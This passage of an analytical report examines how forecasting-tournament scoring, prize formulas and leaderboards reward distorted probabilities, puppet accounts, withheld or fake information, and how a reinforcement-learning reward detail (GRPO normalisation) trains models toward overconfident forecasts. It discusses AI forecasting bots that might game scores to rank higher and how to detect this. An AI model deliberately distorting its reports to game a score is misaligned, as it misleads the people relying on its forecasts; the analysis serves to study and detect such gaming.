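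Both of them needed some idea of their rivals' forecasts. A bot's developer can get one by running several common language models on the questions, because many rival bots use the same models. In the final step, a computer can use ordinary optimisation to find the submission most likely to win, and it can repeat this for every contest.

### How much an honest expert loses

Sempere and Lawsen used simulations to estimate how much a forecaster can gain from distorting their forecasts. Their main simulation had five questions and 31 entrants, with prizes for the top three. Each question asked for a quantity, so entrants answered with a bell-shaped curve instead of a single probability. Thirty of them got the centre and width of the curve slightly wrong. The other, a perfect forecaster, knew the exact distribution from which the simulation drew each answer.

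| What the perfect forecaster did | Chance of finishing in the top three |
|---|---|
| Reported honestly | 13.5% |
| Distorted one of the five answers | 16.2% |
| Distorted two of the five answers | 17.3% |

An entrant chosen at random has a 9.7% chance of finishing in the top three, so with only five questions, even perfect knowledge raises that chance by less than four percentage points. Distorting one answer adds almost three more points. The best distortion of a single answer moved the centre of the curve by 50 units, although the true curves had a typical spread of about 20, so it was a bet on a surprise that nobody else had predicted. Each figure comes from 5,000 simulated tournaments and has a margin of error of about one percentage point. Distorting one answer therefore clearly helped, but the further gain from distorting a second could be luck.

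Sempere and Lawsen found that the incentive to distort a single answer became much weaker after about ten questions. But a forecaster in a longer contest can distort more than one answer. They also simulated a contest with 35 forecasters and ten Yes-or-No questions 10,000 times. Five skilled forecasters each picked the question where their forecast was closest to 50% and changed that forecast to 0% or 100% at random. This group was the most likely to reach the top five, followed by unskilled forecasters and then skilled ones who exaggerated every answer a little. Skilled forecasters who answered honestly were the least likely to reach it.

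The random bet works because it widens the spread of scores. On a true coin flip, an honest forecaster always gets a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who puts 100% on one side scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That is 0.25 worse on average, but in a close contest, improving by 0.25 on one question can be enough to win a prize. A forecaster who would have finished eighth, outside the prizes, loses no money by finishing thirtieth.

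A contest ranking can reward risk even when every entrant reports honestly, because some entrants have unusual views. This is a fault in what the ranking measures. When Sempere and Lawsen simulated 100 entrants and 30 questions, the perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time. Entrants whose answers were slightly off-centre, including some who were mistaken, reached it about 15% of the time. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) found the same problem in simulations of tournaments where the scoring favours the more accurate forecaster in any one-to-one comparison. With many contestants of varying skill, the winner was less likely to be one of the few best forecasters than most people would expect.

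### Metaculus' squared prize

Metaculus avoids a sharp cut-off between winners and losers by dividing the prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total score. It considered paying in proportion to the total itself, but this would have spread the money too thinly, according to Sylvain's Metaculus post *New Tournament Scoring*. Under the squared rule, the best forecaster in past tournaments would have received 21% of the pool on average, and the top ten together 73%.

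Squaring the total makes risk valuable. The variance of a total is the average of its square minus the square of its average. If the total has mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, its expected square is therefore

*μ*² + *σ*²

and a forecaster can raise it by increasing either term. Metaculus also pays nothing for a negative total, which protects forecasters from the worst results of a gamble. For a total that follows a bell curve, the expected square with this protection is

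(*μ*² + *σ*²) × Φ(*μ*/*σ*) + *μσ* × φ(*μ*/*σ*),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of that point.

Metaculus says the rule is "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions. To see how many are enough, suppose the typical rival says 60% on every question and a better-informed forecaster correctly believes the probability is 70%. Reporting 70% earns 15.4 Peer points on a Yes and loses 28.8 on a No, for an average gain of 2.2 points per question with a standard deviation of 20.2. Over 50 independent questions, the total has a mean of 108 and a standard deviation of 143, so most of the total's expected square comes from luck.

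If the forecaster instead reports 78% on every question, the mean falls to 22 but the standard deviation rises to 279. The expected square of the total, counting negative totals as zero because they win no prize, rises from about 29,600 to 43,900. The change cuts the expected score by four fifths but raises expected prize money by almost half.

The table below gives the best report for contests of different lengths. These figures were calculated for this report, not by Metaculus. The calculation assumes the field is large and mixed enough that the sum of everyone's squared totals stays about the same whatever this forecaster does.

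| Independent questions | Honest belief | Best report | Expected total, honest → best report | Gain in expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 78% | 108 → 22 | 48% |
| 70 | 70% | 76% | 151 → 86 | 32% |
| 300 | 70% | 72% | 648 → 619 | 4% |
| 50 | 80% | 84% | 458 → 430 | 7% |

The bell curve is an approximation, but it is close enough here. An exact count for the first row gives a gain of 45%.

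So the claim holds up well for 300 independent questions but poorly for 50. The squared mean grows with the square of the number of questions, while the variance grows only in proportion to that number, so luck matters less as a tournament gets longer. According to Metaculus, the Metaculus Cup adds about four questions a week for four months, or roughly 70. By this calculation, a human entrant with a small advantage could expect about a third more prize money there by exaggerating.

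The last row shows that a forecaster with a large advantage has much less reason to exaggerate. The rule most encourages exaggeration among people who know little more than everyone else. Someone who agrees with the field's 60% and reports it gets a total score of zero and no prize. If they instead report 70% on all 50 questions, without any evidence for the higher number, their expected prize is about a tenth of the honest, better-informed forecaster's.

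Metaculus' previous rule, which made prizes grow exponentially with the score, was worse in this respect. Under that rule, the logarithm of the expected prize is the mean score plus half the score's variance (again assuming a bell curve and a fixed pool). Both terms grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the reward for risk doesn't fade as questions are added. The old rule also gave the top forecaster an average of 41% of the pool. Sylvain adds in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that in some tournaments one person took more than 90%, which discouraged anyone who fell behind early.

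### Sharing out a fixed pool

The calculation leaves out the fact that the prize pool is fixed, so a forecaster's payout also depends on how everyone else did. This alone can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs, even without the square. Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters have a winning chance proportional to their scores, where each score is 1 minus the Brier score. The first believes the probability of Yes is 50%, and the second has reported 100%. If the answer is No, the second scores zero, so the first is certain to win with any report below 100%. The first forecaster's report therefore matters only if the answer is Yes, and raising it from 50% to 80% improves their overall chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

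Under Metaculus' squared rule, the fixed pool limits how much risk a leading forecaster should take. If rivals' squared totals sum to *R*, a forecaster with a positive total *S* receives *S*²/(*S*² + *R*) of the pool. As *S* rises, this share grows at an increasing rate until it reaches a quarter, then at a decreasing rate. A forecaster on course for less than a quarter of the pool therefore gains from a little extra risk, while one on course for more does better avoiding it.

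In the back-tests, the winner's share averaged 21%, so nearly everyone in a typical tournament would have had some reason to take risks. In Sylvain's worked example of the rule, however, five forecasters receive shares of 76%, 19%, 5%, 0% and 0% based on their totals, so the leader should play safe.

### Betting every answer on one scenario

A tournament needs enough questions, and they need to be independent, which is harder to achieve. Suppose a tournament has 300 questions, and the scores on any two of them have a correlation of just 0.05. The variance of the total score is then 16 times what it would be if the questions were independent, so luck matters as much, relative to the expected total, as it would with only 19 independent questions. Adding more questions hardly helps, because at this correlation no number of questions is equivalent to more than 20 independent ones.

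The forecaster who believes 70% when the field is at 60% would then do best to report above 80% instead of 72%, and that report would at least double the expected prize. Metaculus gives lower weights to highly correlated questions, which helps with obvious clusters, but a correlation of 0.05 between questions on different subjects is hard to notice.

Elections are a clear example of a shared cause. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system forecasting political and economic events for 2025 in September 2024, such as whether the US government would resume collecting student loan payments. Suppose the system estimates an 80% chance that payments will resume if the Republicans win the presidency and a 30% chance if the Democrats do, and that either party is equally likely to win. The honest forecast is 55%. To improve its chance of coming first, the system can instead assume a Republican win, report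 80%, and do the same for every other question that depends on the election. It will then have an outstanding score half the time. An operator with two entries could have one assume a Republican win and the other a Democratic win.

Paleka and colleagues also describe a simplified version with coin flips. The flip of a hidden fair coin determines whether every visible coin has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of landing heads. One forecaster always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. The third is honest and says 1/2, since nobody knows how the hidden coin landed.

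| Forecaster's report | Average log score if heads are likelier | Average log score if tails are likelier | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| 1/3 | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 (honest) | −0.69 | −0.69 | **−0.69** |

The honest forecaster has the best average overall but comes second in both cases. With 50 visible flips, the honest forecaster wins this three-way contest about one time in eight, through unusual luck. With 300 flips, that falls to less than one time in 500. A longer contest helped honest forecasters when questions were independent, but here it makes them almost certain to lose.

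It's unclear whether any AI forecaster does this deliberately. Paleka and colleagues doubt that current language models are consistent enough to apply one assumption across hundreds of answers. But a developer could easily make a bot do it by telling the model in every prompt to assume a certain election result.

A leaderboard can also reward such bets when nobody planned them. If 200 bots have slightly different biases about the economy, the ones whose biases happen to match that year's events will rank highest. Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top bot's score then overstates its skill.

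This could happen on ForecastBench. In an early count that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 509 of its 6,402 questions asked whether a company's share price would be higher on a later date. A bot that forecasts 60% on all of them is in effect betting on a rising stock market. In a month when the market rose, it would score well on most of these questions at once, and its developer might conclude that it had become better at picking shares.

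Such a bot is hard to expose with more questions from the same period. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that a single election or stock-market rally affects only one result. A bot that won by assuming a Republican victory in 2024 would need another lucky guess to win in the next period.

### When the leader should move towards the rivals

A forecaster who is already likely to win should reduce risk. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 50 questions on which the forecaster believes 70%, every rival reports exactly 60% and only first place pays. The forecaster wins whenever their total is positive.

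| Report on every question | Yes answers needed to win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 31 of 50 | 92% |
| 70% (honest) | 33 of 50 | 78% |
| 78% | 35 of 50 | 57% |

The forecaster's best report is now closer to the rivals', although its belief and the questions haven't changed. Under the squared prize, reporting 78% was worthwhile because a huge total paid far more than a small one. Here a narrow win pays as much as a large one, so the forecaster does better by staying close to the rivals, where it needs fewer Yes answers to finish ahead.

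MacKay did this himself in the football pool at the University of York. With a few games left in the first tournament, he was leading and his head of department was second. To protect his lead, he made his remaining forecasts much more cautious than his own calculations suggested. He then realised that they were almost exactly the bookmakers' probabilities, which turned out to be what the head of department had been submitting all along, so the gap between their scores could hardly change.

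A forecaster who is behind can catch up only by reporting a different probability from the leader's. Suppose one question is left and both forecasters believe the probability is 70%. If both report 70%, they score the same on that question and the leader wins. The trailing forecaster's best alternative depends on how many points behind they are, using Metaculus's log-score points (100 times the natural logarithm).

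With a gap of 20 points, the trailing forecaster can report 86%. This gains 20.6 points on the leader if the answer is Yes, which gives them a 70% chance of winning. With a gap of 40 points, even the highest forecast that Metaculus accepts wouldn't gain enough on a Yes, so their only chance is to bet on No, the less likely answer. A report of 55% gains 40.5 points if the answer is No, which gives them a 30% chance of winning. A trailing forecaster who believes 70% may therefore report 86% or 55%, depending on the gap, and a reader who saw only the forecast couldn't tell which way to correct it.

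The leader can stop all of this by copying the trailing forecaster's last forecast, provided they can see it in time. MacKay's remedy is to make everyone submit all their forecasts before the first result. Forecasters then don't know whether they are ahead, although they can still guess from their past record against the same rivals.

Monroe and colleagues showed that these tactics can still work when there are many questions, although organisers have often assumed otherwise. In their example, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, which is always either 90% or 10%, while everyone else says 50%. With at least 32 questions, the well-informed forecaster improves their chance of winning by moving every forecast halfway to 50%, reporting 70% for events they know are 90% likely. This remains better than honest or nearly honest reporting, however many questions the organiser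 adds.

The benefit of hedging is tiny, however. If the rivals all say 50% on 32 questions, the honest expert fails to win only about once in 1,200 contests, so few people would bother to hedge. But if someone does, the platform gets probabilities that are wrong by 20 percentage points, and the results would hardly reveal it because the winner would almost always be the same. This error matters more to an organiser who wants to use the forecasts than to one who wants to find the best forecaster.

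Monroe and colleagues also found that two competitors will be roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning, between about 20% and 80%, and is unsure what the other will report. A small change in a competitor's score then changes their chance of winning by a nearly constant amount, so the contest is close to paying them in proportion to their score. Monroe and colleagues doubt that this carries over to a large group of good forecasters. Each has to beat the luckiest of the others, which is much harder than beating any one of them, so even skilled forecasters have a reason to gamble.

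The Metaculus bot tournaments probably resemble that large group, with 274 entrants last summer and many strong ones close together. A bot that leads comfortably late in the season has a reason to move its forecasts towards those of its closest rivals, but most other bots would need to make forecasts that differ from their rivals'. Both tactics are easier if the platform publishes the standings while questions are still open.

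### ForecastBench's Brier Index

Converting a score to a more readable scale can distort incentives in the same way as a prize formula. ForecastBench's Brier Index, which Kučinskas and colleagues first described as strictly proper, takes a square root, which is a nonlinear transformation. Rewarding honest forecasts requires weighing good and bad results correctly against each other, and a nonlinear scale changes their relative weight.

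On 5 March 2026, Kučinskas and colleagues removed the claim and added a correction to the end of the post, under the heading "Properness of the Brier Index". They credit Ege Erdil and Jérémy Andréoletti with spotting the error. Copies saved before that date may still contain the claim.

The incentive to exaggerate fades as questions are added because an average over many of them doesn't vary much. Over a narrow range, even a curve is almost a straight line, and a straight line leaves honest forecasts best. For a forecaster who believes 70% on every question and gives the same report each time, the best report falls quickly as independent questions are added:

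| Independent questions | Report with the best expected Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 87% |
| 10 | 72% |
| 100 | 70.2% |

These figures are also original calculations, and the figure for ten questions agrees with the correction. ForecastBench scores each system on hundreds of questions. Kučinskas and colleagues concede that many of these questions aren't independent, but say that the wide range of subjects and time horizons makes up for this. If every question depended on a single event, hundreds of questions would give the same incentive as one, and the best report would again be 100%.

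Paying a developer according to the Brier Index over a few questions would therefore encourage exaggerated forecasts, so the payer should use the plain Brier score instead. But a developer who wants first place on the leaderboard has the usual reasons to gamble, whichever of the two scores it displays.

The curve also changes how large an improvement looks. When the index was introduced, the best AI systems had a Brier score of 0.103 and the superforecasters had 0.086. Closing that gap adds about 2.7 points to the index, while the same reduction from 0.25 adds only 1.7. Kučinskas and colleagues drew a straight line through past progress to estimate when AI would catch up with superforecasters. Using the same forecasts, they got March 2027 with the Brier score and May 2027 with the Brier Index.

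## Checking what rivals and extra accounts can change

The Peer score and the relative Brier score subtract other people's results from the forecaster's own on every question. As long as a forecaster can't influence those results, honest reporting remains best, because the amount subtracted is the same whatever they report. But forecasters can sometimes change how well their rivals do, or even who their rivals are, and so beat them without forecasting better.

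### Extra accounts that forecast badly

Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the questions she has answered herself. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. Suppose *N* honest rivals have an average log score of *m*, and she adds *k* accounts with an average of *b*. The average she has to beat falls from *m* to (*Nm* + *kb*)/(*N* + *k*), so her score rises by

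*k*(*m* − *b*)/(*N* + *k*).

With 20 rivals who gave the actual outcome a 70% chance and five accounts that gave it 30%, this comes to 0.17, or about 17 Peer points. For comparison, the Community Prediction averages 14.8 Peer points, according to Metaculus.

She has to submit the bad forecasts before she knows the outcome, so they can backfire. If Yes has a 70% chance and the five accounts say 30%, she gains 17 points on a Yes and loses 17 on a No, for an average gain of about 7. Two accounts at opposite extremes avoid this risk. If one reports 99.9% and the other 0.1%, one of them is always badly wrong. Against the same 20 rivals at 70%, she gains 28 points from the pair on a Yes and 20 on a No, without needing to know anything about the question.

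Everyone else who answered the question gains about as much as she does. If her main account also forecast 70%, all 21 honest accounts gain the same 17 points and their order doesn't change. Ranks change only because of questions that rivals skipped, since a skipped question still counts as zero. If she answered ten questions that a close rival didn't, using five bad accounts on each would put her 170 points further ahead of that rival.

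The attack therefore works best on questions that few people answer. Five accounts forecasting 30% add 42 points against five rivals but only 2.4 against 172, the number each bot faced in the spring 2026 tournament.

Prizes can change even if the rankings stay the same. Under Metaculus' squared formula, two forecasters with totals of 100 and 50 split a pool 80/20. If bad accounts add 50 to both totals, the split becomes about 69/31, which raises the runner-up's prize by more than half. The bad accounts finish with large negative totals, but their owner loses no money because the lowest possible prize is zero.

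An operator can also enter a good bot twice. In a large field, a bot that would earn 10% of the pool with one account would earn about 18% with two identical accounts.

A median is harder for a few accounts to shift than an average. Metaculus' older Relative score compared each forecast with the median of the others, and in the first example five accounts at 30% would have left that median at 70%. The median is easier to shift when honest forecasts are spread out. If nine people forecast 50%, 55% and so on up to 90%, five accounts at 10% pull the median from 70% to 57.5%, and anyone who copies the crowd copies that error.

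### Scores that depend on who else enters

An organiser can also change scores this way unintentionally, as Metaculus may have done by entering 62 in-house bots in its spring 2026 tournament. (Metaculus's report also gives the number as 65, which doesn't fit the total.) For an outside bot, *k* is 62 and *N*, the number of other outside bots, is 110. Each point by which the in-house bots do worse than the other outside bots therefore adds 0.36 points to its average Peer score. Only one in-house bot finished in the top 20, so the in-house bots probably made the field easier to beat.

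A weaker field helps the bots that answered the most questions. The table shows how four of the top ten bots would have fared if a weaker or stronger field had changed every Peer score by 1.5 points. Each bot's question count is its published total score divided by its average score.

| Bot and actual rank | Questions answered | Actual total | Total in a weaker field | Total in a stronger field |
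|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preseen-Chestnut, 5th | 228 | 4,162 | 4,504 | 3,820 |
| cassi, 6th | 289 | 4,093 | 4,527 | 3,660 |
| pgodzinai, 7th | 297 | 4,002 | 4,448 | 3,557 |
| CumulativeBot, 8th | 246 | 3,942 | 4,311 | 3,573 |

Cassi overtakes Preseen-Chestnut in the weaker field, and CumulativeBot overtakes pgodzinai in the stronger one, although none of the four has changed a forecast. A change of about four points in the in-house bots' average performance would have had roughly this effect.

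Peer scores earned against different groups of competitors aren't comparable either, and Metaculus gives a similar warning. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged 18.9 against other bots, while the Community Prediction's 14.8 came from competing against Metaculus users, so the higher score doesn't show that GreeneiBot2 is the better forecaster.

Comparisons between seasons have the same problem. Metaculus' best simple in-house bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 the following spring. Metaculus had moved to newer models in the meantime, so the bot hadn't necessarily got worse, but its rivals had improved faster.

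### Several serious entries

Extra accounts can also help an operator who makes an honest effort with each one. A bot's average score is its true level plus some luck, and the standard error measures how large that luck typically is. If equally skilled entries have independent luck, the highest-scoring one will on average be 0.56 standard errors above its true level with two entries, 1.16 with five, and 1.54 with ten.

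In spring 2026, the 95% confidence intervals of the top ten bots were about 8.5 points wide on average, which implies a standard error of about 2.2 points. The best of five such entries would look about 2.5 points per question better than it really was. The winner, GreeneiBot2, averaged only 0.6 points more than the runner-up and 2.0 more than the third-place bot. So a company with five bots that deserved third place could easily have come first with one of them.

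Results from the Metaculus Cup also suggest that luck matters a lot near the top. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* compared the top ten of the spring 2026 Cup with the standings partway through the summer Cup. Two humans and two AIs were still in the top ten. Preseen's bot, which came third in spring, was having "a tough summer".

Bots are unlikely to have independent luck, because many of them use the same language models. In Metaculus' spring survey, the ten best-placed outside bots whose makers responded all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. If a model misreads a question's fine print, several bots built on it are likely to make the same mistake. Subtracting the field's average doesn't remove that error unless the whole field shares it.

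If the scores of five entries have a pairwise correlation of *r*, the best one's expected luck shrinks to 1.16 × √(1 − *r*) standard errors. A correlation of 0.9 seems plausible for five versions of one bot with slightly different prompts. At that correlation, the advantage falls from 2.5 points to 0.8, which is still more than the gap between first and second place.

An operator can avoid this reduction by basing the entries on opposite scenarios. In the earlier election example, one entry would report 80% on every affected question and the other 30%. Whichever party wins, one entry beats the honest forecast of 55% by about 13 points per question on average, while the other does at least 40 points worse.

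If a tenth of the questions depend on the election, the lucky entry's overall average rises by 1.3 points, twice the gap between the top two bots in spring. Both entries have a worse expected score than an honest entry, but the operator can advertise the winner without mentioning the other. Readers can correct for the number of entries only if they know how many there were.

### One-entry rules and their limits

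Metaculus' general competition rules allow each person to enter only once. Anyone who enters again, including through another email address, identity or device, loses all their entries and faces disqualification. In 2024, Metaculus allowed one bot per person or team. Its *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* page for spring 2026 allows one *prize-eligible* bot per user, which limits how many of a user's bots can win money, but not how many can appear in the ranking. A company that mostly wants publicity could enter several bots to get more chances at a high rank without breaking that rule.

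Metaculus can ask prize winners for proof of identity, tax forms and payment details. These checks make it harder for one person to collect two prizes, but they don't cover accounts that forecast badly on purpose, because those accounts never win.

Opening accounts is also easy. Metaculus' 2024 instructions explained how people who already had a personal account could link a second one for their bot to the same Google address, by adding a plus sign and some extra text. Separate email addresses are therefore weak evidence of separate people. Bots have to post their reasoning with each forecast, but a language model can write a plausible argument for almost any number. An organiser would probably notice an account that always forecasts 0.1%, but five accounts with less obviously bad forecasts would be hard to tell from the many honest bots that also forecast badly.

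Checking people before they enter works better. Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, a 2026 contest for code that predicts whether AI systems will answer test questions correctly, required teams to provide every member's name, affiliation and accounts. The organisers had to approve each team before it could submit, and nobody could join more than one. The contest used a plain Brier score, so bad entries couldn't improve anyone else's score. The rule therefore mainly limited how many chances a person had to score well by luck.

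Approval takes staff time and shuts out people who want to stay anonymous. It also can't easily detect two friends who register separately and coordinate their forecasts. (Rules that tie an account's influence to the money it stakes can resist extra accounts without checking identities.)

### Information that forecasters withhold or invent

A forecaster can also influence rivals' forecasts by sharing or withholding information. Suppose 20 rivals are at 60%, and a bot finds a court filing that justifies 95%. If the bot forecasts 95% without sharing the filing and the event happens, it earns 100 × ln(0.95/0.60), or 46 Peer points. If it posts the link and everyone moves to 95%, it earns none. Under the Baseline score, it would earn the same either way. Telling one of the 20 lowers the bot's Peer score by only 2.3 points, so small groups can share information among themselves and lose few points,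 while keeping it from everyone else.

Sempere and Lawsen found that the top ten forecasters on Metaculus' leaderboard commented on between 0.7% and 60% of the questions they forecast, with a median of 9%. They suspect that better incentives would raise these numbers, but they had no comparison group, and writing comments takes time under any scoring rule. More direct evidence came from a top-ten forecaster, who told them of commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". The organisers of a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes ended up requiring at least three comments from each participant.

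Sharing an argument can still be worthwhile because other forecasters may point out a mistake in it. And on sites that show individual forecasts, keeping the argument private doesn't hide much, because a strong forecaster who suddenly enters 100% without a comment has probably found something.

Bot makers publish useful advice between seasons. In *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers*, one of them recommends telling bots about Metaculus' convention that the event in a question hasn't happened yet, because their own bot lost 90 Peer points from overlooking it. Anyone can copy the code of the best open-source bot of spring 2026, which came 11th. Some of this openness is required, since bot makers must complete a Metaculus survey to qualify for prizes.

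Rivals can learn more from the compulsory comments, which Metaculus hid in its 2024 tournament until a question closed and then published. This stopped rivals from using them on that question, but hundreds of old comments show which sources a bot relies on and which way its forecasts tend to lean. A rival can use this to predict the bot's next forecasts, which helps in choosing the entry most likely to win. Comments on a closed question about April petrol prices may also help with an open one about May.

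False information can also be profitable. Sempere and Lawsen quote a FiveThirtyEight article about PredictIt, a site where people bet on politics. In July 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica released a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, by 30% to 26%. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before closing at 70. Someone who knew the poll was worthless could have bought at the bottom and sold at a profit within hours. A political scientist quoted in the article thought the pollsters mainly wanted to troll the press and only secondarily to move the market. A statement on the pollster's behalf denied that the poll was meant to move markets. Another fake pollster, CSP Polling, kept releasing polls even after FiveThirtyEight had exposed it.

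The same trick would work in a forecasting contest with no trading. If every rival fell from 78% to 63% and one forecaster correctly stayed at 78%, that forecaster would gain about 5 Peer points on average.

In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this an urgent problem, because forecasting contests were small. Bots could make it worse, since many of them rely on the same few search services and one false article could reach them all. FutureEval's short question windows offer some protection. In spring 2026, each question was open for only 90 minutes, so anyone planting a false story would have had to guess the question in advance or get the story into search results before the question closed. When a question stays open for months, a false story has far more time to spread, but other forecasters also have more time to expose it.

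## Judging whether an AI forecaster is exploiting the score

Nobody has publicly documented a bot on a real forecasting platform deliberately distorting its probabilities to get a better score or a bigger prize. The best-known cases of people gaming a contest, such as Landgraf's win on Kaggle, became public because the winners explained their methods. Language models copy market prices on ForecastBench, but the rules allow it, and the market price may be the model's best estimate.

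Few people have looked for bots that exploit scores, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that bots don't do this than it may seem. A bot could exploit a score because its developer wrote the strategy into the code, because training or repeated tuning selected it, or because the language model read the rules and worked it out. The developer's code or notes would reveal a written strategy. To detect a learned one, researchers would have to compare models that differ only in their training reward. To test whether a model works out a strategy by itself, they would have to change the rules in its prompt and see whether its probabilities change.

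Submitted probabilities alone can't show whether a bot is exploiting the score. Suppose a bot's models estimate 70% and it submits 78%. In a 50-question contest with a squared prize and rivals at 60%, 78% is the most profitable false report. But many developers also try extremising, which pushes forecasts away from 50%, usually by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, this also turns 70% into 78%. Developers usually extremise for an honest reason: when several forecasts are each based on different information, their average tends to be too close to 50%.

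A better test is to check which inputs the adjustment uses. An honest adjustment uses information about the event and the bot's past errors. If the code also uses the standings, the number of rivals or the prize formula, the developer is probably optimizing for rank.

### What developers write into their bots

Metaculus surveys the makers of its tournament bots every season. It received 39 replies in fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners, and 58 in spring 2026. From the spring replies, it analysed the 48 from makers whose bots had competed in the main tournament. To see which practices were associated with good results, it compared each practice with the bots' average Peer scores, using only the 42 bots that had answered at least 100 scored questions.

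| Practice, spring 2026 | Correlation with average Peer score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Checking similar questions or markets | +0.34 | 0.031 |
| Testing the bot against crowd forecasts | +0.17 | 0.318 |
| Capping forecasts at a maximum and minimum | −0.03 | 0.853 |
| Using MiniBench results to design the bot | −0.07 | 0.682 |
| Combining several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 |
| Extremising | −0.30 | 0.055 |

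None of these correlations is statistically significant after Metaculus corrects for testing 33 features. Before the correction, four of the 33 had a p-value below 0.05, while one or two would be expected by chance alone.

Some of the fall results were different. According to Metaculus, 86% of the fall prize winners combined several forecasts, and 38% capped them. Among those winners, capping had the strongest correlation with the score of any practice, at +0.48. But about 7 of the top 15 winners capped their forecasts, compared with about 4 of the other 14, so the correlation rests on a difference of about three bots, and it had disappeared by spring. Of the winners, 34% looked up similar questions that had already resolved, while none of the ten non-winners did. Developers who judged their bots against the Community Prediction did slightly worse than other winners in fall and slightly better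 than other bots in spring, so the difference is probably noise.

The 33 features don't include updating, but it would hardly have mattered in these tournaments because each spring question was open for 90 minutes and only one forecast per bot counted.

The correlation between extremising and lower scores is equally consistent with a failed attempt at calibration and a deliberate gamble, because a bot that exaggerated its forecasts to win a prize would also expect a lower average score.

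The makers' comments are more informative. Of the 37 whose advice Metaculus published, several had tried extremising to improve accuracy and dropped it because it seemed to do harm. One came 20th in the fall with a simple bot, then added extremising, blending with the crowd's forecast and several other features. The new version fell to about 63rd, but it also skipped questions when its research was thin, which probably lost it points. Another maker called checking prediction markets one of the two most useful additions to their bot.

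Bot makers pay attention to how the tournament scores them. One advises others to make sure their bot submits on every question, which ranking bots by their total score is supposed to encourage. Another found that about two thirds of the money spent running the bot went on practice questions that didn't count.

One comment is closer to an example of betting on a single scenario, which contests can reward. The bot's maker had told it to assume that 2026 would be more chaotic than the previous two decades, an assumption that would move many forecasts together. But there is no mention of rank in the comment, and someone who really expects a chaotic year should forecast that way.

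The bots that Metaculus runs itself are easier to judge, because it has published their full prompt for binary questions. In the prompt, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster being interviewed for a job, and supplies the question, the resolution criteria, a news summary and the date. It asks the model to describe how the question could resolve Yes and how it could resolve No, and reminds it that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The prompt doesn't mention the score, the other entrants or any prize. Metaculus has used much the same prompt since 2024, and one of its bots won the tournament in early 2025, so a bot can win without a prompt that describes how the contest works.

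The surveys are good evidence that most makers of outside bots are trying to be accurate, but they can't rule out that a few are exploiting the score. None of the 33 features concerns rank, prizes or extra entries. The results also come from a little over a quarter of the scored bots, and Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* warns that their makers selected themselves. Prize winners have to answer the surveys, but a developer with a profitable trick would have a strong reason not to describe it.

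### What training selects

Developers can also train a language model to forecast. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded answers more likely. For forecasting, developers use past questions, and the reward is usually the Brier score with its sign reversed. If a flawed reward is higher for 95% than for an honest 80%, answers ending in 95% become more common. This doesn't require the model to know the formula, or the model or its developer to intend any exaggeration.

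*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that rewards for correctness alone don't penalise overconfidence. If a forecast counts as correct whenever it is on the right side of 50%, then forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same reward.

Training can go wrong even when the reward is a proper score, as Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a relatively small model, with 14 billion parameters, on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the negative Brier score as the reward. For each question, they gave the model news headlines published before the forecast. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

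Turtel and colleagues trained one model with GRPO, a widely used method that takes the rewards for a group of answers to each question (here four), subtracts the group's average from each, and divides by the standard deviation. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, it gave a probability of 0.000 that Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. When they removed the division and changed nothing else, the share of forecasts below 10% or above 90% fell to 7.9%.

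To see how the division can do this, suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model answers 80% twice and 95% twice.

| | Brier score of 80% | Brier score of 95% | Reward for 95% after the division |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Yes (80% chance) | 0.0400 | 0.0025 | +1 |
| If No (20% chance) | 0.6400 | 0.9025 | −1 |
| Average | **0.1600** | 0.1825 | **+0.6** |

Under the Brier score, 80% is better on average because it loses much less when the answer is No. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and every loss the same size, so the forecast that wins more often gets the better reward, and training moves the model towards 95%. The reward is no longer a proper score because it depends only on which forecast came closest. This creates the same incentive to exaggerate as a contest that rewards only first place.

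Turtel and colleagues' best system avoided the division, trained on about 100,000 additional generated questions, and combined seven forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for the market price. So training made the model more accurate, and the distortion came from a detail that a label such as "trained on the Brier score" leaves out.

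The choice of training questions can introduce a similar flaw. To avoid an excess of early Yes answers in their test set, Turtel and colleagues kept only questions whose scheduled end had passed. They don't mention applying this filter to the training questions, and a model trained without it could learn to expect events too soon.

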